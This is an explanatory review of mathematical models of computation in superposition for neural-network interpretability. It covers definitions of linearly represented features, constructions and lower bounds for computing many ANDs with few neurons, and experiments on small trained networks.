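# Mathematical models of computation in superposition as a foundation for interpretability

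## What it means for a network to represent a feature

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, from the weights and internal signals of a trained neural network, what the network computes and how. This would be fairly easy if each unit stood for one recognisable thing, but most units do not. A widely held explanation is superposition, in which a network stores features as overlapping directions so that a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions. In 2024 Kaarel Hänni, Jake Mendel, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lawrence Chan showed mathematically how a network could also calculate with features stored this way, and offered the result as groundwork for interpretability. Their theorems depend heavily on how they define what it means for a network to represent a feature.

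Each layer of the networks in these models takes a list of numbers x and outputs another list, ReLU(Wx + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each output number is the activation of one neuron, so a layer with d neurons (width d) turns every input into a point in d-dimensional space, called its activation vector. A feature is a property of the input that the network may keep track of, such as whether a picture contains a dog. In these models, each feature is a variable that is 0 or 1.

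A single neuron in an image model can fire for a cat's face, a cat's legs or the front of a car (AISafety.info, *What are polysemantic neurons*). Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reviews evidence that they are widespread. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the language model GPT-2, only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2%, captured more than half the variance in a neuron's behaviour. An earlier study cited in the post found that neurons in a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

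*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed superposition as the reason that single neurons often respond to several unrelated features. High-dimensional space has room for many nearly perpendicular directions, so a network can give each feature its own direction even when features far outnumber neurons. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, other active features add error when one feature is read. This error, called interference, stays small if features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input.

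Three features fit into two dimensions, for instance, if their directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is on, the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction is 1, and with each of the other two directions it is −1/2. A ReLU turns the −1/2 into 0, which makes the readings exact. If two features are on together, each reads 1/2 instead of 1.

Adler and Shavit (2024) note in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a network computing in superposition must have polysemantic neurons. But a network can also have polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, if two neurons store two features along the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), both neurons respond to both features. There are only as many features as neurons, though, and the vectors (2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2)/3 recover the two values without error.

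### From storing features to computing with them

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known early demonstration in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features kept only the two most important. When the features were sparse, it stored more of them, with some interference between them.

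Elhage and colleagues mainly studied storage, but they included one example of computation, in which 40 neurons had to produce the absolute values of 100 features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the plain method uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the trained networks fit in more features than they had neurons. But features shared neurons only in the middle layer, since the input and output each had a separate slot for every feature. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the same criticism in a later post, saying that the 2022 model shows how to compress variables and read them out again but not how to compute on them in compressed form.

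Early in 2024, Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni addressed the missing part in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, a long forum post that covered attention as well as ordinary layers. They described it as a lightly edited version of about four months of private notes. Its central problem was the universal AND, which means computing the AND of every pair of features in one layer. With Chan, they expanded the post's first section into a workshop paper with formal proofs, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., August 2024).

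### Three definitions

Write a(x) for the activation vector that an input x produces at some layer, and f(x) for the value of a feature on that input. The usual test for whether the layer holds the feature is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier, on the activations. If some probe can get every input right, the feature is linearly separable: there is a vector r such that

r · a(x) < r · a(x′) whenever f(x) = 0 and f(x′) = 1.

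Hänni and colleagues call this weak linear representation. It puts no lower limit on the gap between the two groups. Their own definition asks for the value of the feature as well. Features f₁, …, fₘ are ε-linearly represented if each has a read-off vector rₖ such that

|rₖ · a(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε for every allowed input x,

where the reading may also include a constant. With ε below 1/2, every ε-linearly represented feature is separable with room to spare, because absent features read below ε and present ones above 1 − ε.

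Suppose the activation vector is the sum of the directions φⱼ of the active features. If feature k is active, its reading is rₖ · φₖ, which should be near 1, plus an interference term rₖ · φⱼ for every other active feature. If each interference term has magnitude at most μ and the inputs are s-sparse (at most s features are active), the total interference is at most sμ. Keeping it small therefore requires both near-orthogonality and sparsity.

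The remaining definition formalises what Elhage and colleagues did. It passes the readings through a ReLU and asks for a small error on average:

E ‖F(x) − ReLU(R a(x))‖ < ε,

where F(x) lists all m feature values, R stacks the read-off vectors, and ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. (Elhage and colleagues trained on squared error; the formal version averages the length itself.) The ReLU wipes out negative interference for free. In the example of three directions in a plane, the ReLU reading is exact when at most one feature is on, whereas the best reading without a ReLU, two thirds of the dot product plus 1/6, errs by 1/6 every time. And because the error is an average over all inputs, a network can satisfy this definition while failing badly on a few of them.

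### Why separability is too weak

A network needs to use its features in further computation, but a layer may be unable to compute the AND of two features even if each is linearly separable. Theorem 9 of the paper shows this with a square whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. One feature is "in the right half" and the other is "in the top half". For each feature, a straight line separates the points that have it from those that don't. The AND of the two features is true only in the top right quarter, and points inside that quarter come arbitrarily close to points outside it. A ReLU layer followed by a linear readout is a continuous function, so its output cannot jump from 0 to 1 at the edge. No layer, however wide, can therefore compute this AND with an error under 1/2 at every point.

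Whether a layer can separate the quarter in the bare sense depends on whether the halves include their edges, a detail that the paper's proof sketch gets wrong. The sketch leaves the edge out of both halves (x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0). Three neurons are then enough, since ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which is positive exactly where both features hold. The theorem holds if the top half includes its edge (x₂ ≥ 0). Every point (t, 0) with t > 0 then belongs to the AND but has points outside the AND directly below it, so by continuity its reading must equal the cut-off value. The origin is outside the AND but is the limit of the points (t, 0) as t approaches 0, so its reading also equals the cut-off value. A point in the AND and a point outside it therefore have the same reading, which separability forbids.

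The example requires inputs arbitrarily close to the boundary. On a finite set of inputs, every separable feature has some gap, and a wide enough layer with large enough weights could separate any combination of such features. In practice, then, the problem with separability is that a smaller gap requires a steeper next layer, which magnifies any noise more.

ε-linear features do combine, and cheaply (Theorem 10). Let u and v be readings of f₁ and f₂, each within ε of the truth. One neuron computes ReLU(u + v − 1). With perfect readings this gives 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise, and since a ReLU never enlarges an error, the result is within 2ε of the AND. A second neuron, ReLU(u + v), minus the first gives the OR, also within 2ε. (The read-off formulas printed in the paper's sketch contain slips; these ones work.) If ε is 0.1, the AND comes out within 0.2, an AND of two such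 ANDs within 0.4, and one more round makes the guarantee useless. So the features compose, but a deep network needs some way to clean up as it goes.

### Whether the AND is already there

An obvious objection is that the layer has not computed anything, because the AND was linearly present in its inputs all along. There is something to this. Take the reading (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4:

| x₁ | x₂ | AND | Reading | Error |
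|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The error is 1/4 in every case, so by the definition the inputs represent their AND for any ε above 1/4. No linear function plus a constant can have a smaller maximum error, because its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the AND, these sums are 1 and 0, so the sizes of the four errors must add up to at least 1, and at least one error must be 1/4 or more.

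Vaintrob and colleagues answer that an error of 1/4 is too large for later layers to compute with. Suppose a later layer must compute (x₁ AND x₂) + (x₃ AND x₄). Adding the two readings gives (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1)/2, which treats all four variables alike and so loses the pairing. It equals 1/2 both when only x₁ and x₂ are on, where the right answer is 1, and when only x₁ and x₃ are on, where the right answer is 0. Linear combinations of linear combinations are still linear, so the ReLU's contribution is to reduce the error below 1/4. This seems a complete answer to the objection, but it means that the claim that a feature is "represented" is incomplete without a value for ε.

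A stronger version of the objection allows the probe a nonlinearity of its own. ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) reads the AND exactly from the inputs, so it is unclear why the layer should count as having computed it. Vaintrob and colleagues concede part of this, but reply that the allowance has no natural stopping point. If the probe could include the whole body of GPT-3, everything readable at the end of GPT-3 would count as "already computed" in the word embeddings at the start. The embeddings do contain that information, since anything a deterministic network computes is a function of its input. Vaintrob and colleagues suggest that "computed" may have to be relative to the component that does the reading, in which case an ordinary layer and an attention head could have different sets of computed features available to them. They do not claim a very strong case for the linear standard, but they expect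 that some variant of their construction would still compute many new features under any reasonable alternative.

The linear standard has at least a mechanical justification, since a neuron first takes a dot product with the previous layer's activations. The standard also affects how many features a layer can store. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation (the activation vector is a sum of feature directions) from linear accessibility (a dot product recovers each value within ε). If any decoding method is allowed, about s log(m/s) neurons are enough to store m features of which s are active. With linear decoding, the number of neurons needed grows roughly with s², and s² log m are enough.

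Garg and colleagues also prove that for binary features stored as sums of directions, nearly the same s² requirement applies even if the probe only has to separate present from absent. They prove that adding a ReLU after the probe does not lower this requirement. In this setting, requiring ε-linear representation instead of just separability therefore takes very little extra storage, which strengthens the case for the stricter definition.

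### Why bound every output

Vaintrob and colleagues do not use squared error, the standard measure in machine learning, because it can rate a useless answer above a useful one. Suppose a layer should produce 1,000 outputs, one of them 1 and the rest 0. Answering all zeros gives a total squared error of 1, while being off by 0.1 on every output gives 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The all-zeros answer scores better even though it doesn't show which output should be 1, whereas a threshold of 1/2 recovers every correct value from the second answer. With errors of 0.1, all zeros has the lower squared error whenever there are more than 100 outputs, and a layer that computes all pairs of just 15 features has 105.

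The choice of error measure affects how much superposition a model will show. Vaintrob and colleagues consider d dimensions and inputs with one feature on at a time. If each output's error must stay within a fixed bound, the number of features that fit grows exponentially with d. In small experiments with squared error, they found that the best number to store grows only about as fast as d log d, because the many small interferences add up. Toy models trained on squared error may therefore understate how many features a network could hold.

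The bound has drawbacks too. Nobody can train on it directly, because the loss is flat inside the tolerance and jumps at the edge, which leaves gradient descent no slope to follow. A single misread input among millions also violates it. Ordinary training applies neither measure to a network's middle layers, since it scores only the final output. The error that is acceptable in those layers depends on how much the later layers can absorb, and Vaintrob and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked a good model of that.

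### What the definition assumes

The framework assumes that features are binary, sparse and linearly readable, and Hänni and colleagues list all three assumptions as possible failings. They thought it an open question whether even a significant fraction of real features are sparse. The binary assumption leaves out features that carry a quantity. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes features that mark the presence of something from "value-coding" features, which hold a coordinate or a trigonometric value along a direction, and reports results suggesting that networks use some value-coding features.

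The claim that all features are linear directions has counterexamples. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) collects several, including days of the week and months of the year, which some language models arrange in a circle. It also describes an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black stone" and "white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. The network's representation was therefore linear, but for a feature that the researchers had not thought of first.

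Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation means little unless it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. The ε-definition includes these through a, f and the set of allowed inputs. In the mathematical models, the allowed inputs are all s-sparse combinations of features. Nobody can write down the equivalent set for a language model, so researchers can test the claim only on the sample of text they have chosen.

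## Computing more functions than there are neurons

The simplest way to compute the AND of every pair of features is to give each pair its own neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Since m features form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, 1,000 features need 499,500 neurons. This solution works even if every feature is on at once. When only a few are on, almost all of these neurons output 0, and Hänni and colleagues show that a much smaller layer can compute the ANDs by sharing neurons among pairs.

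### Sharing neurons among pairs

Their construction connects neurons to features at random. Each neuron has weight 1 on each feature with probability p and 0 otherwise, and every neuron has bias −1. A neuron therefore counts the active features it is connected to, subtracts one, and outputs the result if it is positive.

Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both of two features gives an estimate of their AND. A layer of d neurons has about p²d such neurons. The two features and the bias contribute x₁ + x₂ − 1 to each of these neurons' inputs, as in the one-neuron solution. All the error comes from other active features connected to the same neurons, and it can only raise the estimate.

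Suppose s features are active. If both members of the pair are on, each of the other s − 2 active features adds 1 to a neuron's output with probability p. If only one member is on, it cancels the bias, and each of the other s − 1 active features again adds 1 with probability p. If neither is on, a neuron outputs 0 unless at least two active features are connected to it, which is much rarer. The last column below is for 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons, p = 0.05 and three active features.

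| Members of the pair that are on | Correct reading | Average error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | (s − 2)p | 0.05 |
| One | 0 | (s − 1)p | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0 | about s(s − 1)p²/2 | 0.007 |

About 25 neurons serve each pair in this example, and the layer is a fiftieth of the size of the one-neuron-per-pair solution.

These errors are averages, and the worst pairs have much larger ones. A pair has about 25 neurons on average, but the pair with the fewest, out of 499,500, has only five or six. For a pair with five neurons, a readout that should be 0 will be 0.6 or more on about 1% of the inputs where one of the pair's members and two other features are on. Across all pairs, a few percent of three-feature inputs produce at least one error of 1/2 or more. Since ε-linear representation must hold on every input, this layer does not achieve it for any ε under 1/2.

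Widening the layer reduces the error. Theorem 1 sets p = log² m/√d, which gives each pair of inputs about log⁴ m neurons while p shrinks as the layer grows. For a fixed s, an error of ε then requires a width of Õ(1/ε²), where Õ leaves out constants and powers of log m. At a fixed error, the number of neurons grows only as a power of log m, while the number of ANDs grows as m².

But the omitted factors are large. The proof uses a width of order log⁸ m/ε². With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, that is more than five million neurons for 1,000 features, ten times as many as the plain solution. The bound is loose and a real layer could need fewer, but Vaintrob and colleagues, who devised the construction, found high interference at widths of hundreds of neurons. Theorem 1 is therefore good evidence about how the number of neurons needed grows, but not about what a layer of ordinary size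 can do.

### When the inputs are in superposition too

Theorem 1 assumes that each feature has its own input coordinate. In the middle of a network, the features would instead be overlapping directions in one activation vector. A natural fix is to estimate each feature with its read-off vector and pass the estimates to the same random wiring. Both steps are linear, so a single weight matrix can perform them together.

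This adds noise because each neuron is connected to about pm features, almost all inactive, and each inactive feature now reads as a random error of about √(s/d) instead of 0. These errors have random signs and partly cancel, so their total is about √(pms/d). With p near 1/√d and s fixed, the total stays small only if m is well below d^(3/2), or equivalently if the width d is well above m^(2/3).

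The paper's abstract gives this figure, Õ(m^(2/3)), for the one-layer task, but Theorem 2 gives Õ(√m) for what seems to be the same task. The appendix doesn't fully resolve the difference. It repeats the √m bound for a fixed s, but the one-sentence proof relies on a more general theorem that, as printed, has a condition that cannot hold for features stored with interference of order 1/√d. The proof therefore does not clearly establish √m. The appendix derives m^(2/3) only for the layers that clean up errors in deep networks.

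Corollary 4 is stronger than either figure, since it allows m to be any fixed power of d if exactly s features are active on every input. So the m^(2/3) requirement appears to come from this particular wiring, or from running many layers, rather than from the one-layer task itself.

### Random layers

Corollary 4 relies on a layer whose weights are random rather than designed. Theorem 3 shows that if the weights are drawn from a normal distribution and all biases are zero, the AND of every pair of features can be read from a wide enough layer. The readout for a pair adds up the outputs of the neurons whose weights on the two features have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of the rest, and rescales the result.

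If at most one of the two features is on, the total averages to zero, because flipping the sign of the weight on an inactive feature leaves the neuron's output unchanged but reverses its sign in the sum. If both are on, a neuron's two weights reinforce each other when their signs match and partly cancel when they differ. With no other feature active, neurons with matching signs output 0.80 on average and the others 0.33, in units of the weights' standard deviation. The difference is the signal, and the noise around it shrinks as 1/√d.

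Such a layer also handles inputs in superposition well, because it acts directly on the stored vector without estimating all m features one by one. Only the s active features contribute. Corollary 4 assumes exactly s active features because each extra one weakens the contrast between matching and non-matching neurons, so the right rescaling depends on s. For inputs with varying numbers of active features, the appendix adds two layers that bring every input to roughly the same length.

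Hänni and colleagues take Theorem 3 as evidence that real networks could learn to compute this way, since training starts from random weights. The theorem does not show that training would keep or use these ANDs. It also makes any successful probe harder to interpret. Networks trained on the universal AND in *Compressed Computation* (2025) learned a dense version of the circuit, not the sparse wiring of Theorem 1.

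### Running deep circuits

One layer of ANDs is enough for any layer of two-input logic gates, because the other gates are linear combinations. For example, x OR y is x + y minus the AND, and x XOR y is x + y minus twice the AND. A single layer can also compute ANDs of n features, with bias −(n − 1) in place of −1. Computing a whole circuit in one layer this way requires a width that grows exponentially with the circuit's depth, so stacking layers is better for deep circuits, although errors then compound from layer to layer.

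Hänni and colleagues solve this with an error-correction layer (Lemma 7), which returns the same features with less interference. It assigns each feature a new random set of about √(d/s) neurons, with a weight of +1 or −1 on each. The layer reads every feature from the noisy input and adds the results to the assigned neurons. Without noise, each neuron's total would be a whole number, usually 0. If the noise is under 1/3, a staircase function made from a few ReLUs restores that number exactly. The remaining interference comes from overlaps between the new sets and is of order √(s/d), however noisy the input was.

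The noise at a neuron must stay under 1/3 even though the neuron collects small errors from about m/√(sd) features. This limits m to about d^(3/2), which gives the appendix's figure of m^(2/3) neurons. For a million features, that is 10,000 neurons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The construction in Theorem 8 alternates AND layers with error-correction layers, so a network of width Õ(m^(2/3)s²) and depth 2L can run a circuit with m gates per layer and depth L, where L can be as large as any fixed power of m. The network gets the right answer on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which the circuit is s-sparse.

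That condition requires that at most s gates be on in each layer of the circuit, not only at the input. This excludes circuits with many NOT gates attached to rarely active features, because those gates are on almost all the time. Some such condition is probably unavoidable. Adler and Shavit point out that computing pairwise ANDs in one layer with even modest superposition on arbitrary inputs would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a widely used assumption about how fast any algorithm can find two perpendicular vectors in a large collection.

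### A lower limit

Adler and Shavit proved the first lower bounds for computation in superposition. In their problem, a network must compute m′ chosen ANDs and output them in a specified order. Even a fixed set of pairs has m′! possible orders, and each order requires different parameters, so most orders take at least log₂(m′!) bits to specify. For a million outputs, this is about 18.5 million bits. If a layer stores those bits as 8-bit weights in one square matrix, it needs about 1,500 neurons.

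In general, the parameters must hold on the order of m′ log m′ bits. With a constant number of bits per parameter, this requires on the order of m′ log m′ parameters and √(m′ log m′) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. The argument assumes nothing about the activation function or the architecture until the last step, from parameters to neurons. It still holds if the network is wrong on a constant fraction of inputs, provided that fraction is below one half.

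Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches the bound, with about √m′ log m′ neurons, a constant number of layers and no errors when at most two inputs are active. The required network size grows exponentially with the number of active inputs. In the design of Hänni and colleagues, each input has a random set of neurons, and a pair of inputs is read from the neurons their sets share. Adler and Shavit instead give each output its own random set and connect both of the output's inputs to that set, if each input feeds only a few outputs. Inputs that feed many outputs still get their own sets. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the width of their construction grows as m′^(1/2), compared with m′^(2/3) for Theorem 8.

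Theorem 1 is consistent with the lower bound, even though a layer whose width is a power of log m makes about m²/2 ANDs readable. First, the read-off vectors, one per pair, are not counted in Theorem 1, whereas Adler and Shavit require the network itself to place its results in a compressed vector, ready for the next layer. Second, their bound applies to a network design that can compute any chosen list of ANDs, whereas the universal AND is a single fixed function, which may have a very short description. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, there is only one way to choose all the pairs, so the counting bound falls to zero.

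Theorem 1 therefore describes how many ANDs an observer could read from a layer, not how many the network can use. The next layer has to select the ones it uses and store that selection in its weights. Hänni and colleagues give a compatible estimate in their appendix, where they expect a network to be able to store and compute with around d² features.

### How wide the stored vector must be

In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give exact constants instead of growth rates, but for a narrower question. They store m features along random directions, switch on s of them at random, and ask how wide the stored vector must be for a separate threshold gate to read each pair of features. They do not count the gates, so their widths are not comparable with Adler and Shavit's.

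When m is vastly larger than s (log s is small next to log m), the required width is s log m times one of these constants:

| Requirement | Threshold at 3/2 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs correct, with probability near 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Expected number of wrong outputs near 0 | 16 | 4 |

The first row follows from a short calculation. An inactive feature reads as noise of about √(s/d), and the largest of m such readings is about √(2 log m) times that. A pair with one feature on should sum to 1, which is 1/2 below the threshold, so the largest noise must be under 1/2. This gives d > 8s log m. Pairs with both features on should sum to 2, and there are so few of them that their worst noise is smaller. The threshold can therefore move up close to 2, which doubles the margin for pairs with one feature on and cuts the required width to a quarter.

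The second row is larger because gates share features. One unusually large reading makes many gates fail together, and these rare events account for most of the average number of errors. In one simulation with an extremely large m, all 4,096 random trials had no errors, even though the expected number of errors was 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

Averaging over outputs misleads in the opposite direction because it can hide frequent errors. With 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁴, one network had at least one wrong output on 85% of inputs, but the expected fraction of wrong outputs was 7 × 10⁻²². If someone who knows the stored directions can pick the active features, the required width rises to the order of s² log m, the same growth that Garg and colleagues found for storage with linear decoding. So a claim that a layer of a given width computes every pairwise AND should specify an error criterion.

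### From logic gates to small networks

Real networks presumably do more than combine binary variables. Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel at Apollo Research extended the approach from logic gates to small networks, many of which share one large network, with only a few in use on any input. They concluded that how many small networks fit depends on their total parameter count, not their total neuron count. Their error calculation for several layers was wrong, and the 2025 sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, repairs the construction.

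The repaired version copies each small network's neurons onto several neurons of the large one and reads them back by averaging. It places the copies so that any two neurons from different small networks share at most one neuron of the large network. If the large network has width d, the small ones have width w, and s of them are active at a time, then about d²/(s²w²) small networks fit, up to logarithmic factors. A layer of the large network has d² weights and a layer of a small one has w², so for a fixed s this limits the small networks' total parameters. Like Adler and Shavit's bound, the number of small networks that fit grows as the square of the large network's width, whereas the number of features that a layer can merely store grows exponentially.

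Computation requires far more resources than storage because an inactive network's weights remain in place. Signals from active networks leak into inactive ones through shared neurons, pass through their weights, and return to the active networks as noise in the next layer. The noise therefore depends on the total number of small networks, not only the number that are active. It first appears in the second layer, so toy models with a single computing layer cannot show it.

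*Rotations in Superposition* tests the construction with hand-coded weights. Each small network has width 4 and rotates a two-dimensional vector if an on/off variable is 1. The variable was added late, because the theory assumes that small amounts of noise don't affect inactive networks, and a plain rotation passes noise on. A large network of width 1,000 could hold 250 of these small networks without sharing neurons. With one active network, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the formula gives 62,500. In practice, it was hard to fit even about 500, because errors overwhelmed the computation within a few layers. More active error correction might keep the computation stable for longer, but according to the post, it probably wouldn't allow many more networks to fit.

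This raises the question of how language models memorise so many facts. The post suggests that the facts may not be independent. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the capital of France is Paris" have the same answer, so a model could use the same neurons to produce it both times. Bushnaq has also begun splitting the weights of GPT-2 Small into simple parts, and so far has rarely found more parts than there are neurons in a layer. Based on this early evidence, Bushnaq doubts that any real model comes close to the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight.

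## Whether trained networks compute this way

Hänni and colleagues proved that networks can compute in superposition, but their proof doesn't show whether training produces networks that do. To look for an example, researchers first have to decide what would count as one, and they could disagree about whether even the designed layers qualify.

In the universal AND layer, each neuron has a random set of features and fires when at least two of them are active. The layer can therefore be described without mentioning superposition, as d neurons that each compute a function of the form "at least two of this set are on". Vaintrob and colleagues raise this objection to their own construction, and concede that the neuron description can be shorter. For 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and a connection probability of 0.05, a list of each neuron's features takes about 2.9 million bits, while a list of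 the neurons that serve each of the 499,500 pairs of features takes about 124 million. But this difference isn't decisive, because a pair's neurons can be found from the overlap between its two features' sets of neurons. A list with one set per feature also takes about 2.9 million bits.

Vaintrob and colleagues reply that the right description depends on what later layers use. Suppose each neuron's set is a natural family of features, and two active members of any family are a sign that an image shows a dog. If the next layer adds up the neurons, the neuron description is better. If the sets look arbitrary and later layers take individual ANDs as inputs, it makes more sense to say that the layer computes ANDs in superposition. They expect the second case to be common if superposition is common.

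This seems right, but if so, nobody can tell from one layer alone whether a trained network computes this way. Small trained networks mostly avoid the problem, because the experimenter chooses the functions that the network must output. A convincing case then needs more functions than neurons, and a lower error than any network could reach by giving some functions a neuron each and ignoring the rest.

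### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

Dan Braun and colleagues built a candidate for computation in superposition in 2025, as a test case for parameter decomposition (splitting a network's weights into simple parts). *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) describes and re-examines the design. The network has to compute the ReLU of each of its 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. Most of the inputs are 0, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. One neuron can compute one ReLU exactly, so the plain solution gets 50 outputs right and ignores the other 50. Ignoring an active input gives an average squared error of 1/6, so the plain solution's average error per active input is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network did better than this on sparse inputs, and it responded about equally to all 100.

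The improvement came from a side effect of the architecture. A fixed random matrix first mapped each of the 100 inputs to a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. A residual connection carried the resulting vector past the neurons unchanged to the output, where the transposed matrix turned it back into 100 numbers. The target was x + ReLU(x), and the residual connection was meant to supply the x. But random directions are not exactly perpendicular, so it supplied x plus a small mixture of the other inputs. To match the target, the neurons had to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M cancels the mixture.

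Bhagat and colleagues found that the advantage depended on M. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat 0.083 on sparse inputs, and up to a point, a larger M gave a lower loss. When they took a network trained with M and continued training it without M, the loss went straight back to the plain solution's level, so the mixing did not merely help training find a good solution. They did not work out the whole mechanism. A hand-made network derived from M alone also beat 0.083, but by less than the trained one.

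With the residual connection removed, training with squared error gave the plain solution, not superposition. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the connection and also changed the loss to the average fourth power of the error. (Heimersheim also co-authored the critique.) Squared error treats one error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 as equally bad. With fourth powers, the single large error is a hundred times worse, so the loss penalizes ignoring a feature much more than a little interference everywhere.

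With each input active 2% of the time, the new network learned all 100 functions about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across features was 3% of the mean, compared with 100% under squared error. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave similar results. These figures count only the error where a feature is positive, so they leave out false readings on inactive features. The fourth-power loss includes them, and it was about 28 times as large for the plain solution as for the trained network. This is good evidence that the functions shared the 50 neurons. It also supports what Vaintrob and colleagues suspected, that toy models trained on squared error understate how much superposition is possible.

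### The mechanism

The input weights cluster around 0.34 and −0.02. Each feature has a large weight on five to seven neurons, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A positive input activates the neurons in its codeword, and the ReLU removes the small negative signals in the others. The output weights are almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights (the pseudoinverse is the matrix that comes closest to undoing them). Because codewords overlap little, the output weights read each feature from roughly the neurons in its codeword.

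To test whether the codewords identify the features, researchers took the activation values from one feature's codeword and placed them on another feature's codeword of the same length. The largest output was always the second feature's. So the choice of neurons determines which feature the network outputs, and the exact activation strengths matter little. But the test involves only one feature at a time, so it doesn't measure how well the code tolerates interference.

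A stricter test rebuilds the network from the description. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept only the pattern of codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the output. They then replaced the learned codewords with designed ones.

| Network | Fourth-power loss (trained network = 1) |
|---|---|
| Half the features exact, the rest ignored | 28 |
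| Random codewords of five neurons | 1.90 |
| The same, with overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Learned codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords, equal use of neurons, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |

The best of the designed codes does as well as the learned one, so the particular codewords that training found don't seem to be special. Most of the remaining 12% or so comes from differences among individual weights, which are only partly understood. For instance, neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights.

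In this network, as in the 2024 constructions, each feature has a small set of neurons, the sets overlap a little, and the readout averages over a set to reduce interference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the match suggestive rather than exact, because Hänni and colleagues studied ANDs of binary features and this network computes ReLUs of continuous ones.

The network also computes twice as many functions as it has neurons, whereas the universal AND computes a number of functions that grows as the square of the number of features. The network's accuracy is modest. A single active feature of value 1 produces an output of about 0.81, because scaling down every output also reduces the interference. Each input and output has its own dimension, as in the absolute-value example of Elhage and colleagues. When the inputs had to share 50 dimensions, the errors were still spread fairly evenly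 (a standard deviation of 20% of the mean), but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether the mechanism was the same.

### Learned ANDs and learned codes

In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained networks on the universal AND task, mostly with 100 features, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 neurons to compute the ANDs of all 4,950 pairs. The networks learned a dense circuit in which each neuron had a substantial weight on every feature. The weights took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest.

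For any pair of features, there are then four types of neuron. The table gives their outputs for a bias of 0.05 when no other feature is active.

| x₁ | x₂ | Weights 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, −0.25 | Weights −0.25, 0.1 | Weights −0.25, −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

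Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two inner ones and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Other active features add noise, and averaging over the many neurons of each type reduces it. Newgas calculates that the variance of a reading is approximately of order s²/d, compared with s/√d (ignoring logarithms) for the sparse 2024 design. Dense wiring is therefore less noisy when few features are active and the layer is wide. Training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours spreading a computation over many neurons. The circuit stayed dense even with 4,950 neurons, enough to give every pair its own neuron and make no errors.

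The contrast with the 2024 design is smaller than it looks, because that design is sparse only in very wide layers. For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, its connection probability, log² m/√d, is 0.67 (with natural logarithms and a constant of 1), so it would also connect each neuron to most of the features.

A more serious doubt is how much of this the networks learned. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the pattern of readout weights was similar, and the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. This fits the theorem that a random layer already makes every pairwise AND readable. As in Theorem 1, the readout also has separate weights for every pair, which a later layer of limited size would not have room for. With ten or more active features, some networks added the two inputs instead of computing their AND.

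*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) gives a small network a harder format, in which the features share dimensions both at the input and before the output. The network receives a weighted sum of the vectors for a few tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn from a vocabulary much larger than the dimension of those vectors. It must assign equal probability to each of those tokens and zero to all others.

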